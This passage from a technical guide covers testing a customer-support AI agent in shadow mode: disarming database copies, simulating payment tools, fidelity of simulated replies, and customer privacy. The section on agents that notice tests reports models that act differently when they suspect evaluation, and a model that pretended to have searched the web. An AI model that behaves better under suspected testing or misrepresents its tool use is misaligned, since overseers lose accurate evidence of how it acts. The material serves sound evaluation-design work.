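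Several vendors do part of this automatically. Neon removes database subscriptions from a new branch before it starts. Microsoft lets only administrators into a new copy and switches off its background operations, which stops workflows, emails and mailbox synchronisation, according to Microsoft's guide. This protection ends if the team switches background operations back on, which it has to do for the copy to behave normally. Pending posts to Yammer, Microsoft's workplace social network, then go out, and colleagues see them twice if the copy is still connected to the company's real Yammer network. Microsoft therefore advises connecting the copy to a test network before switching them back on.

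WooCommerce's *How Subscriptions Handles Staging Sites and Migrations* describes a different safeguard for online shops. The software stores the web address where the shop first activated it. If the address changes, the software treats the site as a copy and stops automatic payments and subscription emails, though other emails may still go out. A copy under the same address, such as one on a new server, stays live and keeps charging customers. If someone first activates the software on a test site, it treats the test site as the real shop.

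Odoo's *Neutralized database* lists what Odoo now disables in test copies, including scheduled actions, outgoing emails, bank synchronisation, payment providers and delivery methods. A red banner marks the copy. *Copying Production Odoo to Staging Without Emailing Your Customers* (Apengu, 2026) explains the mechanism, based on a reading of the code. Each module (an add-on for payments, say, or deliveries) can include a file of database commands that disable it. Odoo runs the files it finds and skips modules without one, giving no warning. Odoo's own modules are well covered, but a module the shop wrote itself stays active unless its developer added the file.

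Apengu's most important finding for a shadow run is that Odoo disables webhooks and scheduled rules in the copy, but leaves on any rule that runs custom code when a record changes. The agent's ticket update is one such change. If the shop has a rule that tells the warehouse to send a replacement whenever a ticket closes with the label "late", the agent's update to the copy could make the warehouse ship a real parcel.

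Apengu works for a company that sells Odoo hosting with this clean-up included, so he has a reason to stress the gaps, but he quotes the code, which anyone can check. Odoo says in its documentation that every duplicate it creates for testing is disarmed, but Apengu found that duplicating or restoring a database leaves everything active unless someone asks for the clean-up. A team should look for the setting that Odoo stores after the clean-up, then compare the commands the clean-up ran with the list of installed modules.

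Apengu recommends disabling each connection, overwriting its password and emptying its queue, because a developer may later switch the connection back on to test something. Odoo disables the real mail servers in the copy and adds an active one with an invalid address. Emails then fail visibly instead of going out through a server named in the copy's start-up command.

Disarming a copy also makes it less realistic. If closing a ticket normally triggers a rule that adds a note or reopens the case when the customer has another open order, the agent should see that happen. Where possible, the team should leave such rules running and redirect only their outside connections to the interception layer. The team should also block all other outbound traffic before starting the copy, because a list of connections to disarm will probably miss at least one.

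## Can a simulator stand in for the real systems?

The shop cannot branch its payment provider, but it can simulate it. A simulator answers the agent's calls and tracks their simulated effects, so an order the agent has refunded still shows the refund when the agent looks again. It can also refuse a call, whereas a fixed stub reply reports success even if the order has no money left to refund.

How far a team can trust a simulator depends mainly on how the simulator produces its replies. Code built from a system's real replies can behave much like that system for a limited set of tools. Language models write convincing replies for almost any tool, but in tests they often got the resulting state wrong.

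### Three ways to answer a refund

A coded simulator is an ordinary program with its own small database and rules. A replay simulator stores real calls with their replies and looks for a stored call that matches the agent's. A model-based simulator prompts a language model with the tool's schema, the agent's call and a description of the current state, and the model generates a reply and an updated state.

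Suppose the customer paid 60 euros for the late parcel. The agent refunds 40 euros and then reads the order again.

| Simulator | Reply to the refund | Second look at the order |
|---|---|---|
| Coded | Checks that 40 euros are available, subtracts them and returns a refund number | Shows 40 euros refunded and 20 left |
| Replay | Returns a real reply if the recordings contain this refund, and otherwise usually an error | Returns the order as recorded, normally without the refund |
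| Model-based | Writes a plausible confirmation and adds the refund to its state | Shows the refund, if the model has updated and read the state correctly |

If the agent asks for another 40 euros, the coded simulator rejects the request, provided its author thought of the rule. The model-based simulator will probably reject it too, but might not do so every time.

### Code built from real calls

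The shop uses only a few of its payment provider's functions, so a developer could write a simulator for them fairly quickly. Finding out how the provider really behaves is harder, because its documentation leaves a lot out.

For *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built simulators from recorded calls so they could test agents on personal applications such as Slack and Instagram without using anyone's real account. They first ran the real tools with test accounts and recorded the replies. People wrote valid calls, and a language model altered them to make invalid ones, for example by leaving out a field or combining contradictory arguments. A model then used the recorded replies to write a Python program that simulates each tool. The finished programs run without the model.

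The researchers compared the simulator with 50 real calls to 14 tools in Lark, a workplace application with chat and calendars. Half of the calls had succeeded and half had failed. Before replaying each call, they loaded the simulator with the data that must have existed at the time, so that a missing user or calendar could not cause a mismatch. The simulator agreed with the real tool about success or failure in 47 cases. A simulator built from documentation alone agreed in only 29. It rejected 13 of the 25 calls that had succeeded, which Wang and colleagues blame on restrictions that the model had invented. It also returned generic error messages where the real tools had returned specific ones.

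This is a small test on one application. Every call began from a correct state, so the test doesn't show how mistakes build up over a long task. The shop's developers could still copy the method by sending valid and invalid refund requests to the provider's test account, recording the replies and writing the simulator from those. Any difference between the test account and the live one would carry over into the simulator.

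### Recorded replies

Replay seems the safest choice because the agent receives a response the real system once returned. But an agent rarely makes exactly the calls in the recording.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, built a replay simulator to train agents on tools whose live versions change their answers and limit repeated calls. A language model first explored 993 tools, and the researchers stored every call and reply. When an agent later makes an identical call, the simulator returns the stored reply. Otherwise, a language model compares the new call with the closest recordings and does one of three things:

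- It returns a stored reply unchanged if the calls mean the same, for instance if one uses the plural of a search term.
- It writes a new reply based on the stored ones if the calls differ in a detail, such as the requested file format.
- It returns an error if the calls differ in meaning.

Over 124,765 calls, agents received an unchanged real reply 51.5% of the time, a newly written one 13.8% of the time and an error 34.7% of the time. The errors keep invented facts out of the run, but some may reject sensible calls that nobody had recorded. Lu and colleagues found that in successful runs, about 24% of calls departed from the recorded solution, so agents could still take other routes. In failed runs, 66.8% departed from it substantially. They conclude that errors mostly fall on calls that were wrong anyway. This is plausible, but an error can also cause a run to fail.

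Firefly's results don't extend to refunds, because it covers only tools that need no login and keep no state between calls. Of roughly 3,000 servers, 240 passed this and the other filters. If the shop recorded its own staff's refunds, the agent's calls would often not match them. For example, the agent might try to refund 40 euros where a staff member refunded 25. A simulator with Firefly's rules would return an error because the two calls differ in meaning.

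Replay works better for the courier's tracking page, which the agent only reads. The shop can replay the copy it saved when the complaint came in, and should use that copy for that complaint alone. Firefly similarly gives priority to recordings from the current task when several could answer a call, because the task's correct answer came from them.

### Language models with a state to maintain

A model-based simulator needs only a description of each tool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, prepared simulated versions of 8,578 tools from the specifications in a single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Gecko lets an agent rehearse a task before it touches the real tools. It first checks each call's tool name, required fields and data types against fixed rules. A language model then checks whether the values make sense. For example, a tool that expects a stock symbol should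 reject "Apple Inc.", even though it is valid text. If the call passes, a model writes the tool's reply and updates a short summary of the task's state, such as the number of apples in a shopping cart.

In a test, the rules caught every error of form. The models caught 63% to 71% of errors of meaning, depending on the model, and rejected no correct calls. So if a support agent enters the ticket number instead of the order number, the simulator might report a successful refund when the real provider would have found no such order.

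Zhang and colleagues had no correct answers to score the simulated replies against, so they tested the replies indirectly. They took attempts at multi-step tasks that the benchmark's official checker had already marked as successes or failures. A language model judged each attempt twice, once using the real tools' replies and once using simulated ones. It recognised 96.7% of the successes with real replies and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of the failures with either. The simulated replies therefore preserved most of what the judge needed, but this doesn't establish that each reply was accurate.

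The simulator's record of the state strongly affects what it invents. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni et al., 2026) describes a PayPal system for testing agents on shopping and account tasks, including refunds and disputes. Each test starts from a written list of facts, such as the customer's balance. After every tool call, a separate model, the state tracker, works out what the database would now contain. It rereads the whole conversation each time so that a mistake in one state doesn't carry over into the next, and it changes the record only if the tool reported a successful write. The simulated tools then answer from this record.

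An automated judge found that the tools had invented facts in 1.33% of runs. When the researchers replaced only the state tracker with GPT-4o, a weaker model, this rose to 3.61%. Removing some of the starting facts also led to more invention. People checked 50 of the tracker's intermediate states and found 92% of them correct. If every state in the late-parcel case had an independent 92% chance of being right, all four would be right about 72% of the time. (Real errors are probably not independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

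### A correct reply with the wrong state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test and got much worse results. It gave seven models 400 tool calls from 167 software environments, along with the tool's program code and the complete state before each call. The models had to predict the reply and every change to the stored data. The researchers compared each prediction with the result of running the code.

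The models got the resulting state right 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Letting them reason at length before answering raised the second range to 19% to 25%. A second set of 1,300 calls shows how accuracy depends on the number of changes.

| Changes made by the call | Resulting state fully correct, weakest to strongest model |
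|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |

The partial recovery at seven changes probably comes from repetitive calls, such as one that blocks seven consecutive dates in a calendar. Models have more trouble with calls that make several different changes. A refund, for example, may reduce the amount still available, change the order's status, record the time and add an entry to the payment history, which puts it among the calls that models handle worst. When models failed on calls with at least three changes, they left out 68% to 79% of the new records they should have added.

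A prediction failed if even one field was wrong, including a timestamp that no model could have known. But unknowable fields like this appeared in only 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they don't explain most of those failures. The strict scoring may explain part of the gap between these results and PayPal's 92%, for which people judged whether each state was correct. Newer models may also do better than these seven.

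In a shadow run, the most troubling errors are those where the model gives the right reply but gets the state wrong. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. The support agent would read that its refund had succeeded, and nobody would notice a problem until the agent looked at the order again.

Liu and colleagues also describe individual failures. Some models refused valid calls for false reasons. When a tool should have stored three wildlife sightings, one model rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected the same sightings for having invalid latitudes, although all the latitudes were valid. In another case, the call was for an analysis of Toyota's shares, and a model added one for Sony.

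Models also produced responses that contradicted the state they were given. In one case, the supplied data listed a task as "in progress", and the call was meant to mark it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2's response said the task was already complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro's cited a nonexistent unfinished task that had to come first, and MiniMax-M2.7's said the task did not exist. A payment simulator could similarly refuse the 40-euro refund because the order "has already been refunded". The agent would have no reason to doubt this, and the log would show it responding sensibly to a refusal that the real payment system never made.

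### Training a model to simulate

A model trained to simulate environments does somewhat better. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, presents models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with tools, terminals, websites and other environments. The team compared 2,170 simulated replies with the real ones. A language model scored each simulated reply for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, without penalising unpredictable details such as timestamps.

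The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.71 out of 100, up from 54.74 before the special training. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 58.25. Both did better on tool calls made through MCP, scoring around 70. No model exceeded 38 on web search. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five criteria, and format and consistency were the strongest. Replies can therefore look right and agree with one another but still contain false facts, which makes them difficult for a reviewer to catch.

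There is less evidence that the model stays consistent over a long run. In one example, it imitated the note-taking service Notion through nine successive calls, keeping the same user identifier and linking each block of text to the right parent. This is impressive, but the team chose the example, so it may not be typical. In the benchmark, the model writes one reply at a time from the history of a real run, which is easier than continuing from its own earlier replies.

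The team also found that a simulator's replies are less faithful without a detailed description of the starting state. A shadow run can supply one from the real order, payment and ticket as they stood when the complaint arrived. That description should leave out anything staff did later, because the simulator might include it in a reply and give the agent the answer.

### Simulators in customer support

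Dialpad, which sells phone and customer-support software, has used model-based simulation on a large scale. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with simulated versions of 281 tools from the company's production catalogue. They did not use the live tools because these limit the number of requests, a test might change real customer data, and many have no separate test environment.

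The researchers based the tasks on common procedures from about 350,000 real customer conversations. They turned these procedures into instructions for agents, which experts then checked. They also wrote scenarios with invented customers and kept 500. The simulated tools have the same interface as the real ones. For each call, a language model receives the tool's schema, the arguments, the customer's situation, the conversation so far and any failure the tester wants to cause. It returns a reply or an error the agent can recover from, and updates the state if necessary.

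The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, passed 90.6% of the automatic checks, such as whether it had called the required tools. Language models that judged the whole conversation passed it 45% of the time on average, with individual judges ranging from 33.8% to 58.6%. Correct calls to simulated tools are therefore weak evidence that the agent handled the customer well.

Laskar and colleagues caution that their tools match the production schemas but remain simulations. They also kept only scenarios in which GPT-5.5 could complete the conversation. This filter removes broken scenarios but may also remove legitimate ones that are hard or unusual. A shadow run takes whatever complaints come in, so its simulator will have to handle cases that such a filter would exclude.

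Ready-made simulators are also available. ToolSimulator, part of AWS's Strands software for evaluating agents, uses a language model to answer calls in place of the real tools and lets related tools share state. UiPath, which sells office automation software, lets a team choose whether a test uses the real version or a simulation of each tool.

UiPath's choice suits a shadow run because the agent can read from live systems while a simulator handles its writes. But tools that touch the same record must return consistent results, or the agent will see the same conflict as when a stub confirms a refund that the live order doesn't show. The shop can avoid this by simulating both the refund and the order lookup, starting from the real order's data. It can leave the courier's page live, because nothing the agent does to the order should affect that page.

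### The builder's expectations

A simulator works even if the payment provider doesn't offer a dry run or a test account. The shop can repeat a case as often as it likes, and coded or replayed answers stay the same each time, which makes it easier to compare two versions of an agent. The shop can also simulate events that it might otherwise wait months to see, such as a timeout after the provider has already paid. These planned failures belong in tests separate from the shadow run, because the team can't fairly compare the agent's decision with that of a staff member who didn't face the same failure.

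The main objection is that a simulator returns what its builder expects, and so hides the surprises that a trial should reveal. The most direct evidence is Wang and colleagues' comparison of two simulators. One based on what the documentation led a model to expect was wrong about success or failure in 21 of 50 cases, and one based on real replies was wrong in three. The task that DeepSeek-V3.2 declared complete is further evidence. Liu and colleagues think the model relied on how task software usually works and overlooked the data it had.

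*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows that a simulator's design can change how an agent behaves. The team trained one search agent with a live search engine and another with a simulator instructed to leave full answers out of the short previews in its results. Over the course of training, the agent using the simulator went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to 4, while the other found enough in the real previews and dropped from 2.5 to 1.5. A shadow run doesn't train the agent, but the agent still responds to what each reply contains, so a payment simulator that returns more or less detail than the real provider could change what the agent does next.

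Some evidence goes against a strong form of the objection. The search agent trained in simulation scored 50.3% on real searches, compared with 45.6% for the one trained with the live engine. GPT-4o's score on tool-use tasks rose from 76.9% to 84.6% after it rehearsed them with Gecko's simulated tools. Simulated replies must therefore contain useful information about how real tools behave. But a shadow run depends on specific answers, such as whether a particular customer's refund would go through, and a simulator that is good enough for practice can still get those wrong.

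For the late parcel, the best choice is a small coded simulator of the payment provider that starts from the real order. A model-based simulator is reasonable for tools that the agent rarely uses and that change little. The shop can then test the simulator on its own history, as Wang and colleagues did with Lark. It can take past refund requests that the provider accepted or refused, rebuild each order as it stood at the time, and compare the simulator's replies with the provider's.

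The shop can also keep testing its simulator during a shadow run with almost no extra work, because staff are handling the same complaints with the real provider. When a staff member refunds the late parcel, the shop can send the same request to a fresh copy of the simulator and compare the two replies. If the provider refuses a refund that the simulator accepts, the shop has found a rule that its developer didn't know about.

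## What is lost when the agent cannot see the results of its own actions?

An agent running in shadow can lose the true return values of its actions, the updated state when it rereads a record, real errors and delays, other people's reactions, and the chance to notice and repair its own mistakes. Even a well-tested simulator only imitates the payment provider, and customers can't reply to an email that the shop never sent.

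### Five losses in one complaint

For the late parcel, the stub returns a success message for a 40-euro refund. The real provider might have returned only 32 euros to the card because the customer had paid for part of the order with a voucher. A live agent would have explained this in its email. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested four models on tasks in which tools failed without reporting it. When a detector spotted a failure, advice was added to the text of the tool's reply. This was the only change, and it raised the number of completed tasks from 35 to 90 out of 320.

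Agents often accept a false reply if it looks normal. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault. An agent can therefore accept a stub's false "succeeded" without comment, so a log with no reported problems is not evidence that the replies were right.

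If the agent checks the live order after a stub reply confirms a refund, it won't see the refund. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, rebuilding the exact state of outside systems can be infeasible, but letting an untested model act on the live ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Live systems also time out, reject requests and go missing. In Kraishan's tests, two runs of the same task without an injected fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because models vary from run to run. A missing tool lowered that rate to 39.9%, while a timeout or a renamed input left it within the normal variation. But each fault occurred only once, so the tests provide little evidence about a provider that stays down for an hour.

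Other people's reactions are harder to replace. During the shadow run, the customer reads and replies to the staff member's email, so nobody learns whether the agent's version would have satisfied the customer or started an argument.

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) compared real people with a simulation of them. Ahmed and Khalil had GPT-6.1 Sol direct two workers in Cairo by chat as they built desk lamps over five shifts, then simulated the project with a language model playing the workers and the shops. An early version was too easy because an untested lamp design worked every time. When the model chose the workers' mistakes, it produced only late reports and short detours, so Ahmed and Khalil counted the setbacks in the real chats and imposed them at the same rates. Some differences remained. For example, the simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promised times,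 whereas real technicians had missed three of five.

Simulated customers can still help a team choose between versions of an agent. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Brazilian bank Nubank, using a language model to play customers who responded to whatever the support agent wrote. Across four versions of the agent, failure scores in simulation correlated closely with those in production. That is a small sample, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) recommends comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having real people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

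Finally, the agent loses the chance to repair a mistake. Suppose the customer has two orders and the agent refunds the wrong one. The provider's real reply might name the product, and the agent could then notice the error and reverse the refund. The stub reply copies the order number from the agent's call, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

How much is lost depends on whether the agent would have noticed its errors from the results. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong value, such as another city, and let the agent see the result. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs only the altered run went wrong, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the right value. These were mostly older models, but a newer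 one, Kimi-K3, also struggled. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had agents take over from their own earlier failures without a warning, and Kimi-K3 recognised only 7.8% to 18.5% of the errors.

Agents can repair failures more easily when they receive an explicit error. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors into tasks on a private copy of GitLab, a code-hosting system. Advice on how to recover helped GPT-4o mini, while the Sol and Claude models completed the recoverable cases without it. A shadow run may therefore underrate a capable agent, because the agent doesn't see the real error messages that would have led it to correct some of its mistakes.

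The shop can separately test how well an agent repairs errors. *SecondChance* (2026) restores every agent to the same point after an error, then scores whether the agent corrects the error, tells the user and finishes the task. In a branch, the shop could record a refund on the wrong order and let the agent continue from there.

| Loss | What restores it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| True return value | A dry run, for acceptance or refusal; a tested simulator, for a full reply | Real identifiers, and rules the simulator's developer didn't know |
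| Changed state on a later read | A branch, or a simulator that keeps state | Changes in any system outside it |
| Real errors and delays | A dry run, for real refusals; a simulator, for timeouts at the rates in the shop's logs | Failures after acceptance, such as a refund that the bank returns |
| Other people's reactions | Simulated customers, in part | What this customer would have written |
| Chance to notice and repair | A branch or simulator whose replies reveal the mistake | Clues that only the real system or a real person would give |

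Read-only access restores none of the five, and a stub reply supplies only the form of a return value.

### How long a run stays faithful

The environment's reply to a write it holds back is faithful if the agent takes the same next step as it would have taken after the real system's reply. If each of these replies has the same chance q of being unfaithful, independent of the others, a run with k held-back writes stays faithful to the end with probability (1 − q)^k.

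| Chance q per write | 3 writes | 8 writes | 20 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 92% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 66% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 43% | 12% |

Handling the late parcel takes three writes, so at q = 5% about six runs in seven stay faithful. With 20 writes, just over a third do. Better replies help long runs most. Cutting q from 5% to 1% raises the share of faithful runs by 11 percentage points for three writes and by 46 for 20. The shop can estimate q from its records by counting how often a staff member's write had an unexpected result that changed what they did next.

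Unfaithful replies are rarely fully independent of one another. A disputed payment may change the replies to both the refund and the ticket update, while an ordinary order changes neither. Unfaithful replies then cluster in a few cases, and more runs stay faithful than the formula predicts. If half the cases have a q of zero and the other half 10%, the average is still 5%, but 56% of 20-write runs stay faithful instead of 36%. Errors can also build up within a run. A stub reply that did no harm at first may conflict with a record the agent reads five steps later, so q rises as the run goes on and the formula overestimates the share of runs that stay faithful.

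Ahmed and Khalil give a bound that does not assume independence. For each step, let ε be the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any possible next event. The agent's average scores in simulation and live can then differ by at most R times the sum of the expected ε over all steps, where R is the highest possible score. The expectation is over the situations the agent reaches live, so an error in a situation it rarely reaches adds little to the bound. If ε is 5% at each of eight writes and zero elsewhere, the averages can differ by at most 40% of the maximum score. At 20 writes, the bound reaches 100% and no longer restricts the difference.

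### Where to stop scoring

A practical rule is to score each run up to the first reply that differs from what the real system would have returned, and to mark everything after it as conditional. The write that triggered that reply still counts, because the agent chose it based on true information. Suppose the provider would have refused the refund for the late parcel, but the stub reported success. The team can judge the agent's decision to offer 40 euros, but the closed ticket and the email show only what the agent would have done if the refund had gone through.

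To apply the rule, the team has to find the unfaithful replies. It can compare each stubbed reply with the one the staff member got from the same system, or with the result of a dry run. If neither is available, the cautious choice is to mark the later steps as conditional too.

The rule discards a lot of evidence from long runs. At q = 5%, it keeps an average of 6.7 of 8 write decisions and 12.8 of 20. The twentieth write counts in only 38% of runs, so the team learns least about the end of a case, when a support agent often writes to the customer. The rule also discards the steps that follow a surprise, which may be the ones the team most needs to see.

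Restarting the agent from the real state after each human action recovers some of the steps that depend on earlier results. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of 40 euros and the staff member refunds 25. The team scores the proposal, replaces the agent's refund in the conversation with the real one, including the provider's reply, and asks the agent to continue. The agent then writes its email with the real amount and refund number.

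Williams and colleagues used a form of this method at OpenAI. They took real conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write only the next response. *TraceDance* (2026) also grades a single next turn from a recorded context, without carrying out its actions. OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, but the forecast for one behavior, in which a model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and production, so starting from a real conversation doesn't make up for unrealistic tools at the next step.

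Each restart requires another model run, though the run can stop at the agent's next write. A more serious problem is that the agent always works from somebody else's decisions. In *mini-psych-agent* (2026), agents worked through psychological tasks along a fixed path and disagreed with the prescribed action 43% to 53% of the time. When they followed their own choices in one task, they met different options in 66.6% of rounds. Research on self-driving cars has the same problem. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that scoring a system on an expert's recorded drive tests it in situations the expert created, and often penalises valid alternatives.

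A recorded path also stops being useful soon after the agent leaves it. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, restarted coding agents partway through a task and let them continue in a working environment. When a different model took over early, its first action differed from the recording in 74% to 77% of runs, and only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded states were still valid. Even the original model often took a new path. Both models were small and solved few tasks, but the result is a good reason not to score an agent's fifth step against the fifth step staff took.

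The shop should therefore keep two records of each longer case. The restarted run shows how good each decision is, and the uninterrupted run, marked as conditional, shows where the agent's own choices lead.

### The same 80 tasks with simulated and real tools

Gurram also ran an exploratory pilot that directly compared simulated and real tools. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) each did the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones. The real tools were a web search, a sandboxed Python interpreter, a calculator and a file reader. Gurram counted fabrications, defined as confident answers from a model that had made no successful tool call.

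Over all 320 pairs, the models fabricated in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The difference of −2.2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 1.2, within the 10-point margin that Gurram had set in advance for treating the rates as equivalent. GPT-4.1 alone did not meet that standard. Its rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools, and the interval, from −17.2 to −0.8, extends beyond the margin.

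Much of the variation looks like chance. In 33 pairs, only one of the two runs contained a fabrication. In 23 of these, before any tool ran, the model had chosen to call a tool in one run but not in the other, so the tools' replies can't explain the difference.

This is mildly reassuring about fabrication, but it is weak evidence about a shadow refund, because the pilot did not test business writes or measure whether a simulated reply changed the agent's next step. The models are also old, and a shop would probably not accept a 10-point difference in how often its agent pays refunds.

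### When the agent notices

An agent may also act differently because it suspects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork. In each commercial model family, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked to make this judgment, the benchmark doesn't measure how often they suspect a test unprompted while working.

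A shadow run is less likely to look like a test because its cases are real. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 took 5.38% of production conversations for tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations. When it wrote new responses to real conversations, the rate was at most 2.6 times the production rate. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. When the complaints are real, the remaining work is mainly to make the environment realistic.

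Small details can reveal to an agent that its environment is simulated. In *Trilemma* (2026), an agent treated its environment as simulated mostly because the clock advanced with each tool call. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) reports that agents took placeholder names for a simulated crew as evidence of a test. After the researchers corrected such cues, the agents stopped describing their setting as a simulation in their reports. A shadow run should use the real time, and its placeholder refund number should have the length and format of a real one but contain a pattern that only the team recognises.

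Some recent models often treat invented tool results as suspect. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 hacking exercises in which a language model made up the tool results. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other six models in less than 10%.

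An agent that suspects it is in a trial may be more or less careful than it would be live. A support agent may approve refunds too readily if it thinks no money will move, or follow the refund policy more strictly than it would live if it thinks someone is grading it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad conduct even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models have wrongly said this about real systems.

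The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Yet in one episode it reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, then did as the operator asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on their answers.

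The shop can search its shadow logs for remarks about tests and simulations, score those cases separately, and later check whether such remarks are as common in live work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar comparison to judge how realistic its safety tests are. It also notes that a model may recognize a test without saying so, so a low count doesn't prove that the agent believed its shadow work was real.

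### Should the agent be told?

Some tools tell the agent that its call was held back. Katta's *agent-shadow-mode* describes a Python library whose default reply to such a call includes "shadow": True. There is a reasonable case for this. The agent doesn't have to work out whether a strange reply is genuine, and the team knows that every run happened under the same condition. The team can also ask the agent to assume that each write succeeded and to state where its next step depends on that. If the agent instead discovers the truth by itself, it will be suspicious in some runs and not in others, and the team can't reliably separate them. Openness also avoids deceiving the agent, which some people will value for its own sake.

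A reply such as "Recorded, not executed" may change what an agent in shadow does, because a live agent would never get such a message.

The shop can measure the notice's effect by running the same complaints with and without it and comparing only the first refund decision, which no stub reply has yet influenced. It should also run some complaints twice with the same prompt to see how much the decision varies by chance.

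If live refunds also wait in a queue, as requests do in GitHub's safe outputs, a better solution is to tell the agent in its prompt that a separate process decides later whether to carry out each request. This is true both in shadow and live, so the agent isn't misled, and the team tests it with the same prompt it will have live.

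## What personal data does a shadow run expose?

Real complaints make a shadow run realistic, but they contain details about real customers. The standard for side effects doesn't cover the run's own records, where most of those details end up. A run that changes nothing in production can still copy a customer's address and complaint to several new places.

### One customer in five places

Suppose Ines Hofer of Vienna sent the complaint about the late parcel. The shop had promised delivery on 6 March, and the parcel came on 11 March. She writes that it was a birthday present for her daughter, who was in hospital.

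| Place | What it holds about her | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied store | Her orders and tickets, and usually every other customer's | Developers, and anyone who gets into the test system |
| Prompts sent to the model provider | Her complaint, her order and each step the agent takes | The provider, for as long as it keeps requests |
| Log of intended actions | The 40-euro refund, the ticket text and the unsent email | The team running the trial |
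| Evaluation set | The complaint, every tool's reply and the staff member's decision | Everyone who tests later versions of the agent |
| Reviewer's screen | The agent's email next to the one staff sent | Reviewers, and anyone who receives a screenshot |

The provider receives her data several times, because four tool calls lead to five requests, each containing the whole conversation so far. All five contain her complaint, and the four after the order lookup also contain her address.

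The log can also contain new information about her. If the agent notes that she "often asks for refunds", the shop now holds an opinion about her that no employee wrote. That opinion is personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to draft guidelines from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them (*Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, 2026).

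The team is likely to keep the evaluation set longest, because it builds the set from finished cases to test later versions of the agent.

### Copying the data or reading it live

Read-through avoids the copied store, but personal data still reaches the other four places. It also shows live records to an agent that nobody has approved yet. If the agent's credentials let it read every order, a mistake or a manipulative complaint could lead it to other customers' records. The gateway can prevent this by letting the agent read only orders that belong to the customer who complained.

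If the agent works from a copy of the data, the team can mask personal details before the agent sees them. But the copy is a second store to protect, and people tend to guard test systems less carefully than production. Copying the whole database also exposes every customer's data, even though the run covers only a few hundred complaints.

A branch has the same problem, and if the shop deletes Hofer's record from production, the record remains in every branch the team made earlier. Masking a branch also loses much of the storage saving, because every page with a masked field changes. A team that needs many branches can mask one copy and branch from that, then add each new complaint as it arrives.

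In the late parcel example, read-through access limited to one customer exposes less personal data than a copy of the shop's database. If the agent has to see its own writes, the shop can load that customer's records into an otherwise empty database.

### A test database that Digi forgot

In 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a forgotten test copy. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, created a test database and copied into it the personal data of about a third of its private customers. Digi fixed the fault but left the copy in place.

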